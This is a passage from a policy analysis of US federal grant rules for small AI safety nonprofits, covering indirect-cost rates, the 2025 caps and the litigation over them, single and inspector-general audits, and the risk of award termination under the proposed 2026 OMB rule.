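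Negotiated rates averaged 58% and effective rates 42%. Effective rates are lower because NIH limits overhead on certain types of grant, and because the negotiated rate applies only to modified total direct costs (MTDC), which leave out items such as equipment and large subawards. In one of the economists' examples, a university with a 60% rate wins a grant with $1 million of direct costs, of which $725,000 counts towards MTDC. It receives $435,000 for overhead, an effective rate of 43.5%.

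Effective rates have stayed at around 40% since the 1980s, while negotiated rates have risen. The economists think this may be because universities spend a growing share of their grants on items outside MTDC. When MTDC shrinks but shared costs don't, the negotiated rate has to rise to bring in the same money. A rising negotiated rate is therefore weak evidence that universities are taking a larger share of research funding.

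Indirect-cost rates are percentages of direct costs, so they are higher than overhead's share of the whole budget. NIH awarded $34 billion in fiscal year 2025, of which $9.5 billion, or 28%, went to indirect costs, according to the Congressional Research Service. An effective rate of about 40% gives almost the same share, because $40 of indirect costs added to $100 of direct costs is about 29% of the $140 total.

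For small AI safety groups, the study mainly shows that comparing the 15% flat rate with the university's 58% rate overstates the gap. Both effective rates are lower in the example award, at 12.7% for the group and 46.5% for the university. The difference is still nearly 34 cents per dollar of direct costs.

The study covers medical research at institutions large enough to have negotiated a rate, so it contains little about organisations with six staff. It also measures what NIH paid, which may be more or less than the research cost in overhead. Some critics argue that universities inflate their shared costs because the government repays them, while universities say they lose money even at today's rates, and effective rates alone can't settle that dispute.

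### The 15% caps of 2025

In 2025 several agencies tried to cut universities' indirect-cost rates to 15%. NIH was the first. On 7 February it announced a 15% rate for all new grants and for existing grants to universities, effective three days later. It pointed out that many private foundations pay universities 15% or less. University associations replied that foundations classify direct and indirect costs differently, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

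NSF's *Policy Notice* (2025) introduced a 15% rate for new awards to universities from 5 May. The Pentagon followed in June, according to DoD's *Notice on Indirect Cost Rates for Assistance Awards* (2025). Neither policy applied to independent nonprofits.

Courts blocked all three policies. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently barred the NIH policy in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. The same Massachusetts court struck down NSF's policy in *Association of American Universities v. National Science Foundation* (Talwani, 2025), a suit brought by three university associations and 13 research universities. A preliminary injunction blocked the Pentagon's cap in July.

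The lawsuits relied largely on the Uniform Guidance, as Venable's *Congressional Relief from Indirect Cost Rate Caps for Grantees* (2025) explains. It requires agencies to accept negotiated rates. They can depart from those rates only for a single award or a class of awards, and must publish the policies and criteria they use to justify it. The case against NIH also relied on a ban that Congress passed after the first Trump administration's budget for 2018 proposed capping overhead at 10% of total grant costs. The ban forbids changes to the way NIH's rates work, and Congress has renewed it in every annual funding law since.

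Congress extended similar protection to other agencies for 2026. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by an association of public universities, reproduces the provisions. NSF, NASA and the Commerce, Energy and Defense departments must apply negotiated rates as they did in the 2024 financial year. A separate defence law protects nonprofits as well as universities until the Pentagon develops an alternative that lowers rates.

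After the ruling, NSF put a term in new university awards that would have applied its 15% cap if a later court decision allowed it. NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) removed that term effective 1 September 2026 and confirmed that recipients without a negotiated rate can still charge up to 15%.

The funding law that protected universities reduced the indirect costs that small organisations can recover from NIH. NIH had adopted the 15% flat rate from the 2024 revision of the Uniform Guidance, but the law requires it to treat indirect costs as it did in 2017, when the flat rate was 10%. In April 2026, NIH therefore withdrew both the 15% rate and the newer definition of MTDC (NIH, 2026). Only the first $25,000 of each subaward now counts toward MTDC at NIH. On the example award, a group would receive $52,500 in indirect costs from NIH, compared with $82,500 from NSF.

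Congress probably didn't intend this, but universities kept their negotiated rates while organisations without one had their rate cut by a third. Few AI safety groups seek medical research grants, so the direct damage to the field is probably small. The wording for the Department of Energy carries a similar risk, because it refers to rates as the department applied them in the 2024 financial year, which ended the day before the 15% rate took effect. Agencies don't seem to have read it that way so far. MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards* lists up to 15% for every federal sponsor except NIH on awards since October 2024.

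### The FAIR model and the 2027 budget

In July 2025, ten national associations, working as the Joint Associations Group, responded to the caps by proposing the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. Under this model, an institution would calculate each grant's indirect costs from its actual expenses instead of applying one rate to all of them. The aim is to show funders what the overhead pays for. More than 200 organisations endorsed the group's efforts, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

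Under FAIR, a computing project might no longer bring in overhead at a rate that reflects laboratories it never uses, but it would probably have to keep more records. IFP raises the same objection to a related idea, which would have researchers list every shared cost in the project budget. It is hard to say how much of a university's library or internet service belongs to one grant, and someone would have to estimate and defend the figure each time. A six-person group has fewer shared costs, but no one on staff whose job is to allocate them. FAIR would be an improvement for such a group only if it kept a simple flat rate as an alternative.

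Congress told agencies to study FAIR but not to implement it, as AIP's *FYI* reported when the 2026 funding bills came out. The associations are still pressing for it in the 2027 round.

The president's budget for 2027 again proposes a 15% cap at NIH, along with repeal of the ban that blocks it. The House Appropriations Committee has instead approved bills that would renew the protection at NSF and the Department of Energy. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate's proposals appeared in November. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the protective language as unsettled. OMB's wider rewrite of the grant rules, proposed in May, would not change the rate system.

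### Would a cap help small groups?

The best argument for a cap is that the same budget would pay for more projects. Ten awards like the example cost about $9.5 million at a 55% rate. At 15%, that sum would fund 13. If NSF kept the savings and opened the extra awards to nonprofits, small groups might win some of them. A cap would also end an inequality that is hard to defend, in which a university recovers most of its overhead while a nonprofit with the same overhead rate recovers less than a third.

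The savings from a 15% indirect-cost rate may never reach other researchers. IFP estimates that the rate could cut more than $6 billion from medical research and that most institutions would lose 15% to 20% of their NIH funding. Congress and NIH would decide whether that money returned as new grants. A small group that partners with a university could also be hurt if the university gave up the project.

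A cap would also remove the small group's price advantage. The group in the example now offers for $732,500 what a university offers for $952,500. That difference could become more valuable, because the White House wants agencies to favour applicants with lower rates. OMB's proposed rewrite would build this preference into the award process (AcademyHealth, 2026), and *Higher Ed Groups Bash ED Proposal to Allow More Grant Terminations* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the Education Department has proposed a similar rule. If every university charged 15%, the group would gain nothing from the preference.

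*Do Indirect Costs Rates Matter?* (Ehrenberg and Mykula, 1999) found that among universities with little federal funding, those with higher rates tended to receive less. It found no sign that high rates put researchers at the leading universities at a disadvantage. The paper explains that funders treat the rate as a price at lesser institutions but as a sign of good facilities at famous ones. If the same holds for nonprofits, a low rate helps a small group more against other little-known applicants than against Stanford. The study is a correlation among universities from the 1990s, so it offers only a hint about AI safety nonprofits today.

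IFP expects universities to respond to a cap by moving away from research that needs expensive facilities. AI safety projects often need little more than salaries and computing, so universities could find them more attractive, and small groups would then face more competition. Universities can also cover at least part of a shortfall from tuition or endowments, which a group with one or two donors doesn't have.

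A cap on universities' indirect-cost rates would probably do little for small groups. It wouldn't recover any of the $110,000 shortfall in the example. If the cap covered nonprofits too, as NIH's did for new grants, they would also lose the option of negotiating a higher rate.

Other reforms would address the shortfall directly. IFP discusses a flat rate of 40% to 50% on all direct costs. At 40%, the example group would receive $260,000, which is $67,500 more than its true overhead, so the flat rate would overpay organisations that need no laboratories. Another reform is a common rate for similar institutions, based on the accounts of a few of them. A common rate of 35% for small computing-based research nonprofits would cover the example group's overhead in full, and most groups using it would never have to prepare a rate proposal.

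## Single audits and inspector-general audits

Outside auditors check a recipient's records in two main ways. An organisation above the $1 million spending threshold must hire an accounting firm for a yearly single audit. An inspector general, the independent office that audits and investigates a federal agency's spending, can examine a recipient of any size but chooses only a few each year.

### Who needs a single audit

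The $1 million threshold in eCFR's *Subpart F—Audit Requirements* applies to spending in the organisation's own financial year. For financial years that began before 1 October 2024, the threshold was $750,000, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*.

A group would need four $800,000 three-year grants at once to reach the threshold. Money it receives as a subrecipient and spending under a cost-reimbursement contract with the government also count toward the threshold. Fees for selling a service to another recipient, such as testing a university's model, do not count.

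Groups with one or two grants of that size will therefore not need a single audit. A group that spends $990,000 in federal funds does not need one either, but spending another $10,000 would trigger an audit of the whole organisation. For a group near the threshold, buying a $60,000 server in January instead of December could determine whether it needs an audit.

A group that gets all its federal money from one agency can instead have a cheaper audit of its federal research programme alone, if the agency approves this in advance.

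The single-audit rules do not apply to companies. A university that passes grant money to a company decides what checks to make. A small AI assurance company could therefore avoid an audit that a nonprofit of the same size would need, although government contracts can also lead to audits.

### What the auditor tests

The auditor checks whether the organisation's financial statements are fair and whether its schedule of federal spending agrees with them. The auditor also examines the procedures that should prevent wrong charges (internal controls) and tests transactions to see whether the organisation followed the rules on its "major programs".

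Size and risk determine which programmes are major. In an organisation that spends between $1 million and $34 million of federal money, the auditor must examine every programme above $1 million unless recent audits show that it is low-risk. The programmes examined must make up at least 40% of the organisation's federal spending, or 20% if the organisation itself has low-risk status.

To gain that status, an organisation needs two consecutive years of annual audits, filed on time, with clean opinions on its accounts and no material weaknesses (serious flaws in its controls). The auditor must also have had no substantial doubt that the organisation could stay in operation. Its large programmes must have been free of serious problems, including questioned costs (those an auditor considers unallowable or poorly documented) above 5% of a programme's spending.

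A group facing its first single audit can't have low-risk status, and one that crosses the threshold only every other year may never get it. Dependence on a single donor could also be a problem if the auditor doubted that the group could survive without that donor. But the status makes little difference to a group with one research programme, because the auditor has to examine that programme to reach even 20% coverage.

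### Filing and findings

The organisation must file the audit within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report or nine months after its financial year ends, whichever comes first. The Federal Audit Clearinghouse publishes the filing online, so prospective funders can read the financial statements and any findings.

Auditors must report serious control weaknesses, material breaches of the rules and known or likely fraud. They must also report questioned costs when the known or likely total for one type of requirement in a major programme exceeds $25,000. That is 2.5% of federal spending for an organisation at the single-audit threshold but only 0.025% for a university that spends $100 million, so this rule is more lenient towards small organisations.

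For each finding, the group writes a corrective action plan that names the person responsible and gives a completion date. The agency has six months after the clearinghouse accepts the audit to decide whether to uphold the finding and demand repayment. If the group received the money through a university, the university makes that decision. The auditor follows up the next year.

Single audits often contain mistakes. NSF's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG) checks audits filed by organisations that get most of their federal money from NSF. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for October 2024 to March 2025 records deficiencies in 32 of the 60 filings reviewed. Some were the organisation's fault, such as a missed deadline, and others were the auditor's, such as missing language in a report. The office rejected three filings as unreliable. A group may therefore have to help correct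 an audit it has paid for.

### Below the threshold, and who pays

An organisation that spends less than $1 million in federal awards in a year is exempt from the federal audit requirement for that year, but it must still open its records to the agency, any pass-through entity and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. An inspector general can also audit the organisation. The agency must pay for any additional audit it arranges, but the organisation still has to spend staff time answering the auditors' questions.

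NSF also monitors recipients itself. According to NSF's *Site Visits*, the agency gives four to six weeks' notice, and a visit typically lasts three to four days, in person or online. NSF then has 90 days to prepare its recommendations, and the organisation is expected to answer with a corrective action plan within 30 days. A visit could occupy a small group's director and bookkeeper for most of a week.

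Under the Uniform Guidance's rule on audit costs (§ 200.425), an organisation can charge federal awards a reasonably proportionate share of the cost of a required single audit. An organisation below the single-audit threshold can't charge them for a single audit it chooses to have. A group above the threshold that uses the flat 15% overhead rate may get no extra money for the audit, because organisations commonly treat it as overhead.

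### How an inspector-general audit works

NSF OIG is independent of NSF's management and reports to Congress and to the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. The OIG usually hires an accounting firm to audit recipients.

NSF OIG selects recipients by risk. NSF OIG (2019) said that it used a model to choose institutions and focused on anomalies in their spending, within the limits of its staff and its budget for outside firms. Concerns from Congress and OMB also influence its plans, according to NSF OIG (2024). A selected recipient receives an engagement letter and attends an opening meeting.

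The audit of the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States (ARCUS) illustrates the remaining steps. ARCUS is a nonprofit in Alaska that had revenue of $1.9 million in 2021, including $1.6 million from NSF. Its size makes it a reasonable comparison for a small AI safety group, though it depended far more on federal money than most such groups would. NSF OIG's *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs* (2022) on ARCUS describes how the accounting firm Cotton & Company went about the work:

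1. **Document request.** The firm obtained ARCUS's ledger for seven NSF awards from the start of each award, about $15.5 million of spending in all. It also collected the organisation's policies and earlier audits.
2. **Transaction testing.** It used data analysis to pick 45 transactions worth $551,043 and asked for documents to support each one. In January and February 2022 it interviewed staff about payroll, travel, purchasing, subawards and other procedures.
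3. **Questioned costs.** It gave ARCUS a summary of its results, in case ARCUS had further documents, and questioned $14,847.
4. **Reply.** NSF OIG's process gives recipients 30 days to comment on a draft. ARCUS replied in June 2022, agreed to repay $9,196 and disputed a publication charge of $5,651. NSF OIG issued the report in August with the reply attached.
5. **Decision.** NSF reviewed the reply and drafted a decision, which needed NSF OIG's agreement. It upheld the full $14,847.
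6. **Repayment.** NSF OIG closes its recommendations once NSF confirms that the recipient has repaid the money and corrected its procedures.

Federal policy allows six months for the decision. NSF took more than two years for ARCUS and more than five for a May 2019 audit of the University of Maryland. A university can have $357,108 in dispute for that long without much trouble, but a small group might have to explain the open audit to every prospective donor.

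Recipients do not always have to repay the full amount of an upheld cost. NSF calls a cost "sustained" when it agrees that the auditors had a reasonable basis for questioning it. After a detailed review, NSF may "disallow" a smaller sum, and recipients must repay only disallowed costs. The totals of upheld costs can therefore overstate what NSF recovers.

### What NSF's audits have found

NSF OIG issued six audits of recipients in the fiscal year ending September 2025, about one for every 500 of NSF's roughly 3,000 recipients. An individual recipient's chance of an audit may differ, because the office does not pick at random and most of its audits concern universities.

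The amounts that auditors question vary widely from one half-year to the next. They questioned $130,688 between April and September 2024, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for that period, and $1,918,764 in the following six months. Northeastern University alone accounted for more than half of the larger total.

NSF usually agrees with the auditors. In the 2025 financial year it ruled on 26 audits and upheld $5.78 million of the $5.99 million that auditors had questioned, or 97%. These figures come from NSF OIG's report for October to March and its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for April to September. The recipients were 23 universities and three nonprofits. NSF reduced the amount for seven of the universities, including Oregon State, where it upheld $264,839 of $369,532. It upheld the full amount for all three nonprofits, but three cases are too few to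 suggest that it treats nonprofits more harshly.

The most common errors are fairly mundane. NSF OIG published a compilation of findings from 18 university audits (Report on Research Compliance, 2022). Lish and McCain, who both managed audits of award recipients at NSF OIG, summarise it in *Promising Practices for Award Management* (2022). Universities charged costs that the rules don't allow, applied overhead at the wrong rate or to the wrong costs, lacked documentation, split costs wrongly between projects and failed to follow their own policies. Many said the policies the auditors cited no longer matched what their staff did.

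### Six audits compared

Two other nonprofits appear in the same set of decisions as ARCUS. NSF OIG's *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs* (2022) covers BSCS Science Learning, a science-education organisation in Colorado with about $9.3 million of revenue. NSF OIG's *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs* (2023) covers the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology, a much larger recipient of NSF money.

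The University of Oklahoma had one of the largest sums in question, and NSF OIG's *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs* (2024) covers 237 of its awards. Georgetown and Cornell are the two most recent cases. NSF OIG's *Performance Audit of Incurred Costs* (2026) on Cornell contains six findings.

| Recipient | Costs claimed on the audited awards | Value of transactions tested | Costs questioned | Questioned as a share of costs claimed |
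|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCUS | $15.5 million | $551,000 | $14,847 | 0.1% |
| BSCS Science Learning | $16.7 million | $356,000 | $158,050 | 0.9% |
| Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology | $56.6 million | $4.3 million | $470 | Under 0.001% |
| Georgetown University | $24.2 million | $1.9 million | $105,291 | 0.4% |
| University of Oklahoma | $42 million | $1.6 million | $1,251,186 | 3.0% |
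| Cornell University | $349.9 million | $4.8 million | $121,981 | 0.03% |

The smallest organisation did better than two of the three universities, so these cases don't suggest that small nonprofits handle federal money worse. But being audited can take a small organisation a lot of effort relative to the size of its awards. ARCUS had to document 45 transactions and explain most of its administrative procedures to defend awards worth less than a twentieth of Cornell's.

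Overhead errors caused 70% of the $158,050 in costs questioned at BSCS. In 2018 BSCS charged a provisional rate of 52.35% and failed to adjust its claims when the government set the final rate at 48.73%, overcharging by $63,745. It had also paid a subrecipient 15% for overhead without evidence of a negotiated rate, when the flat rate was 10%, and the auditors questioned the difference of $46,851. The same 15% charge on a new NSF award would probably be allowed under today's flat rate. BSCS refused to repay any of the questioned costs, but NSF upheld all of them.

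These audits can't provide an error rate for federal grants because NSF OIG looks for recipients that seem risky, and the auditors of ARCUS and BSCS chose transactions by judgement instead of at random. The costs they question can also lie outside the sample, as most of the questioned overhead at BSCS did, so dividing questioned costs by the value of the tested transactions would give a misleading rate.

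The selection also leaves out the small groups that matter most here. ARCUS, the smallest of the six, received $1.6 million from NSF in a year, well above the single-audit threshold. None of the 26 audits that NSF decided in 2025 covered an organization closely resembling a six-person group with one grant.

### The case for auditing small recipients

Some small recipients misuse federal money. Most recent examples come from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which funds research at small companies. In one case, a company's founder pleaded guilty after taking part of an NSF grant for personal use. The founder received three years' probation and had to pay $200,000 in restitution, and NSF later barred the founder and two companies from federal awards for three years, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

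Another company agreed to pay $152,500 to settle allegations that included charging NSF for salaries it had already paid with a forgiven pandemic loan. The rule on salary records is meant to expose this kind of double charging. A third company paid $225,000 and gave up $299,947 of its award after it did research abroad but certified that all of the work took place in the United States. It also admitted that it had not properly tracked its employees' time.

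Several other SBIR settlements involve conditions that nonprofit grants don't have, such as limits on venture-capital ownership, so the programme is an imperfect guide to AI safety nonprofits. Misuse also occurs at larger organisations. One university returned more than $402,000 after drawing money more than 90 times while a lead researcher was on leave that the university had not properly reported to NSF. Another returned more than $700,000 because a researcher had falsified data.

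Routine paperwork checks can uncover fraud. NSF OIG (2021) described an audit in which an employee fabricated timesheets and colleagues agreed to backdate theirs. The auditors noticed, asked questions and referred the case to investigators, and the organisation settled for $1.17 million.

The money recovered does not by itself justify the cost of NSF's inspector general. In the 2025 financial year, NSF upheld $5.8 million of questioned costs, and investigations brought in about $3.8 million more. The inspector general's funding for 2024 was $24.4 million, according to NSF's 2026 budget request. The comparison is a little unfair because the office also audits NSF itself and investigates crimes in Antarctica, but it means the financial case for the office depends heavily on deterrence.

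There is little evidence that audits deter misuse of grant money. Lish and McCain report that recipients were less likely to charge unallowable costs if they checked risky expenses continuously instead of waiting until an award had ended. This is an observation by auditors, not a controlled comparison, and it supports internal checks more directly than outside audits. The possibility of an audit presumably encourages such checks, but the amount of money recovered doesn't show how much misuse was prevented.

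At a House subcommittee hearing on research-grant fraud, the Republican chairman, Rich McCormick, urged the Justice Department to put prevention ahead of punishment. The senior Democrat, Emilia Sykes, asked why the committee was pursuing grant fraud while overlooking what she considered more serious fraud in the Trump administration, according to COSSA's *House Science Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Federal Research Funds*.

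### Missing documents and misuse

A missing document is not evidence of misuse, which is the best reply to the case for auditing, and ARCUS is a good example. More than half of its questioned costs were shares of software and internet bills. ARCUS had charged one NSF award 75% of the price of some software in 2015, and seven years later it could not document how it had reached that figure. It said it had considered the size of each grant and the needs of each project, which sounds reasonable. The auditors found no extraordinary circumstances that would have justified a second phase of testing.

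The disputed publication charge was for an article that thanked NSF and other funders. An NSF official had approved the acknowledgement's wording in writing, but ARCUS had no documented reason for charging the whole cost to one award.

The auditors also reported problems that involved no questioned costs. Supervisors had approved five timesheets after the Monday 10 a.m. deadline in ARCUS's own policy. ARCUS had also given a partner a risk score of 1 when its scoring method produced a 4, though both scores meant "low" risk. ARCUS promised to rewrite the timesheet policy to match what its staff could manage. Auditors hold an organisation to the policies it writes, so a small group is better off with a short policy it can follow than with one borrowed from a university.

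But an auditor who sees only "75%" can't distinguish a careful estimate from an invented one. The overcharge at BSCS also cost the government money, even if nobody intended it. The record gives good reason to check salaries, overhead and the division of costs between funders, but much less reason to check when a supervisor approved a timesheet.

### Fewer audits since 2025

NSF OIG now audits fewer recipients. The numbering of its reports suggests that it did at least 14 such audits in the 2024 financial year, compared with six in 2025 and one, of Cornell, between October 2025 and March 2026. In those last six months, it also temporarily limited its reviews of single audits to high-risk filings and completed 28 reviews, down from 55 in the previous six months.

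An acting inspector general led the office throughout 2025 and into 2026. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by 26%, to $18 million, and its staff from 92 to 66. NSF (2026) noted in an April letter that the board the office reports to was also incomplete. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of more than a dozen other agencies, including the Defense Department.

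A small group is less likely to face an NSF inspector-general audit than it was a few years ago, but this saves it little because it still has to keep the same timesheets, invoices and explanations in case an auditor asks for them.

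## The risk that an award is suspended, ended or reclaimed

An auditor can make a group repay a cost it charged wrongly. A federal agency can also end an award because the agency's priorities have changed, even if the group has done nothing wrong. The risk of termination is separate from the burden of paperwork, and careful record-keeping does little to reduce it.

### How the same loss affects different recipients

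How long a group can survive losing an award depends more on its reliance on federal money than on its size. An $800,000 award over three years brings in about $22,000 a month. If a six-person group that spends $100,000 a month lost that award, reserves worth three months of spending would cover the gap for about 13 months, provided its private donors kept paying. ARCUS, which depended on NSF for more than 80% of its revenue, would have lasted less than four months without that money if it had also held three months of reserves.

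A university can spread the risk over many awards. Suppose each award has a 5% chance of ending early in any year (an invented figure), and each early ending costs $75,000, enough to keep two researchers on for three months at $12,500 a month each. A university with 200 such awards would lose about ten a year and could budget $750,000 a year for those losses. A group with one award would lose an average of $3,750 a year, but it would lose nothing in most years and $75,000 in a year when the award ended early.

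### What happens when an agency ends an award

An agency can end an award if the recipient breaks its terms or both sides agree. A clause quoted by the Congressional Research Service also allows an agency, where the law permits, to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". OMB introduced that wording in 2020. According to OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the proposed rule that would replace the current text, agencies have not all used the same termination clauses in their awards. A group therefore has to read its own award to see which ones apply.

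When an agency ends an award, the group's rights depend on the agency's reason. If the agency alleges a breach, it must offer a hearing, and it reports the termination on SAM.gov, where other agencies can see it. If the agency's priorities have changed, it doesn't have to offer a hearing unless another law requires one. In that case, the group keeps a clean record but may have no one at the agency to appeal to.

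Either way, the group can claim the allowable costs it incurred before the termination date. It can also claim for commitments it properly made before that date and can't cancel, but it must make all reasonable efforts to reduce them. Suppose a group signs a one-year, $60,000 cloud contract for its project in January and the agency ends the award on 31 March. The group can claim $15,000 for the three months it used. It has to try to cancel the rest, and keep evidence that it tried, before it asks the agency to pay any of the remaining $45,000.

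Salaries are a greater risk. If the group keeps its researchers on after the termination date, hoping the agency will reverse its decision, it should expect to pay them itself. If it lets them go, an AI company may hire them before the group finds another funder.

### Certifications and the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a director who signs a certificate without checking it could be liable. An honest mistake is not enough for liability. Private individuals, including former employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

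A group that obtains federal money with a false certificate can owe far more than it would repay after an audit. Suppose a group obtained $267,000, one year of the example award, this way. If a court found that the government would have paid nothing had it known the certificate was false, the group could owe three times that amount, or $801,000, before penalties. This is slightly more than the whole three-year award.

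Recipients have long certified facts about their finances and research security. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14173 required agencies to add a more contentious certification, that the recipient runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. Recipients must also agree that their compliance with that law is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The government has to prove materiality in a False Claims Act case, so this term makes such a case easier to bring. A group that runs an AI safety fellowship only for women would be wise to take legal advice before signing.

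Agencies' authority to demand such certificates is unsettled. Inside Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements* reports that the decision in *County of King v. Turner* raises questions about it. That case concerned new conditions on grants that local governments had already received for homelessness and transport projects.

### The terminations of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has terminated billions of dollars in grants, often because it considered them out of line with its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF reviewed its existing awards to check whether they fit those policies. OMB cites a 2024 Senate committee report that classified 27% of NSF's new grants that year as supporting DEI initiatives or "far-left perspectives", compared with 0.29% in 2021.

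The University of California lost more than 1,000 research grants. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* that federal agencies admitted using keywords on diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 to choose which grants to end. The University of California count covers every agency but only one university system, so it can't be used as a total for NSF.

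A keyword search is a crude test of what a project is about. A study of how the diversity of training data affects an AI model's reliability could match a search term, while a study of a model's internal circuits probably wouldn't. Some AI work is also targeted for its subject. OMB's examples of wasteful grants include AI tools for censoring social media. So groups that study misinformation or bias probably face a higher risk than groups that study how AI systems form goals.

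NSF also plans to phase out the office that funds 64% of US social science research, and researchers have sued to block the plan, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. A group that studies how people use and trust AI systems could lose a likely source of funding even if NSF never terminated any of the group's awards.

University of California researchers have had some success challenging grant cancellations in court. NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities had cancelled grants that they said did not align with the president's DEI policies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that the cuts likely violated the First Amendment. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the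 government's appeal, which leaves that ruling in place, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

A group in Berkeley could rely on the ruling if an agency ended its award because of the views its research expressed. The ruling would be less useful if the agency said only that it preferred to spend the money on something else. The Supreme Court's refusal doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country.

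According to OMB, a recipient that considers a termination unlawful can sue in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money, which could come too late to keep a group's team together even if the group won.

These cases are weak evidence about small recipients, because a university system with hundreds of terminated grants attracts lawyers and reporters, while a nonprofit that loses its only grant may just close the project. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that direct federal grants to everyday charities had fallen sharply before this year's dispute over the grant rules. But most of those charities do no research, and the fall may partly reflect fewer new awards. It is therefore unclear whether small research groups have lost awards more often than universities have, though they are more vulnerable when they lose one.

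### Executive Order 14332 and the proposed rule

Executive Order 14332, the August 2025 order that told agencies to look beyond their usual recipients, also directed OMB to require a termination clause in discretionary grants (where the agency chooses the recipient). The clause lets an agency end an award that no longer advances the agency's priorities or the national interest. The order also provided for senior political appointees to review awards before agencies make them.

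On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rule to carry out the order. It would turn the Uniform Guidance from guidance, which each agency adopts separately, into an OMB regulation, so OMB's later amendments would apply automatically to all participating agencies. The regulation's sections on termination and audits would override conflicting agency regulations unless a statute required those regulations. A group with awards from two agencies would have fewer differences between their rules to learn, but neither agency could easily offer it gentler terms.

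**Termination.** An agency could end an award whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest. It would judge this by its priorities and the national interest at the time of termination, not when it made the award. It would have to give a brief reason, and the recipient could submit a short statement of its termination costs. Agencies would have to include this termination clause in nearly all discretionary awards. The change would be fairly modest for awards that already have the "agency priorities" clause and would matter more for those that now omit it.

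**Suspension.** An agency could order a recipient to stop work for up to 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026). On the example award, that would delay about $66,000. The agency would have to consider the effect on the project's budget and schedule, but the group would still have to pay rent and decide whether to keep its researchers.

After expert review, senior political appointees would check that each proposal fitted the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Where applicable, an award would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Peer review would remain advisory, and an agency could publish a call for proposals without making any awards. A small group could spend weeks on a proposal, get good reviews and still be rejected for reasons it could not have predicted.

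### Which changes add work and which add risk

| Proposed change | Added work | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wider termination clause | Little until an agency uses it | An award can end through no fault of the recipient |
| Suspension for up to 90 days | Records of the costs of stopping | Income stops while rent and salaries continue |
| Review by appointees | Little | A proposal can fail after good expert reviews |
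| Universities answer for subrecipients' conduct | More monitoring | A university may drop a controversial partner |
| E-Verify, a federal system for checking the right to work | A check on staff and contractors hired or working under the award | Low |
| A written reason for each payment request | Grows with the number of requests | Payments may arrive later |
| Prior approval for conferences, memberships and publication costs | A request for each | The group pays if the agency refuses |
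| End of most fixed amount awards and subawards | Full cost records where results would have been enough | More costs for an auditor to question |

Conferences would probably cause a small AI safety group the most day-to-day trouble. AI researchers present much of their work at conferences, and the award would have to name the ones that federal money could pay for. A group would struggle to choose conferences for results it didn't yet have. Publication fees matter less, since many AI safety papers appear online for free, but a group would still need the agency's approval before using grant money to pay a journal's fee.

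A pass-through entity, usually a university, would also have to ensure that its subrecipient did nothing that "could significantly damage the reputation" of the university, the agency or the federal government. If the subrecipient did, the university would have to ask the agency whether to end the award. OMB gives no examples of such damage. Some AI safety groups publicly criticise government AI policy, and a cautious university might avoid partnering with them.

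The proposal would also reduce some work. It encourages agencies to ask for short statements of interest before full proposals, which would spare weak applicants much of the effort. Agencies would have to review their own extra requirements periodically and could add audits only where a statute authorised them. OMB could also require agencies to report which types of recipient won their awards, which could help show whether small groups lose out.

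### OMB's reasons and the objections

OMB compares the termination clause to the one in federal procurement contracts, which has long allowed an agency to end a contract for its own convenience. It argues that agencies should not have to keep funding projects that no longer serve the public. OMB considered stricter screening and closer monitoring instead, but concluded agencies would still need a way to stop an award midway. Recipients would know about the clause before signing and would still receive payment for allowable costs up to the termination date.

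OMB partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with contracts. A contractor can recover reasonable termination expenses, while a grant recipient would often depend on the agency's discretion for costs that arose after the termination notice. A contractor can also charge a profit and save some of it for bad years. Knowing about the clause in advance lets a small group decline the award, but it doesn't give the group the reserves to accept it safely.

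OMB's reason for restricting publication costs is that publishing is not essential to most awards and may mainly serve a researcher's reputation. That concern is reasonable for a job-training grant but much weaker for research, where other people need publication to use the results. OMB objects to fixed amount awards because they limit transparency. They do, but their lighter record-keeping also makes them attractive to a small organisation.

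Critics are more worried about political control. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule would politicise how agencies select recipients and cancel grants. A campaign page for scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, objects that it would weaken peer review and limit collaboration. OMB replies that elected leaders should be accountable for how agencies spend public money. Appointees might favour a newcomer such as a small AI safety group over a university they distrust, but a later change of priorities could end the group's only award.

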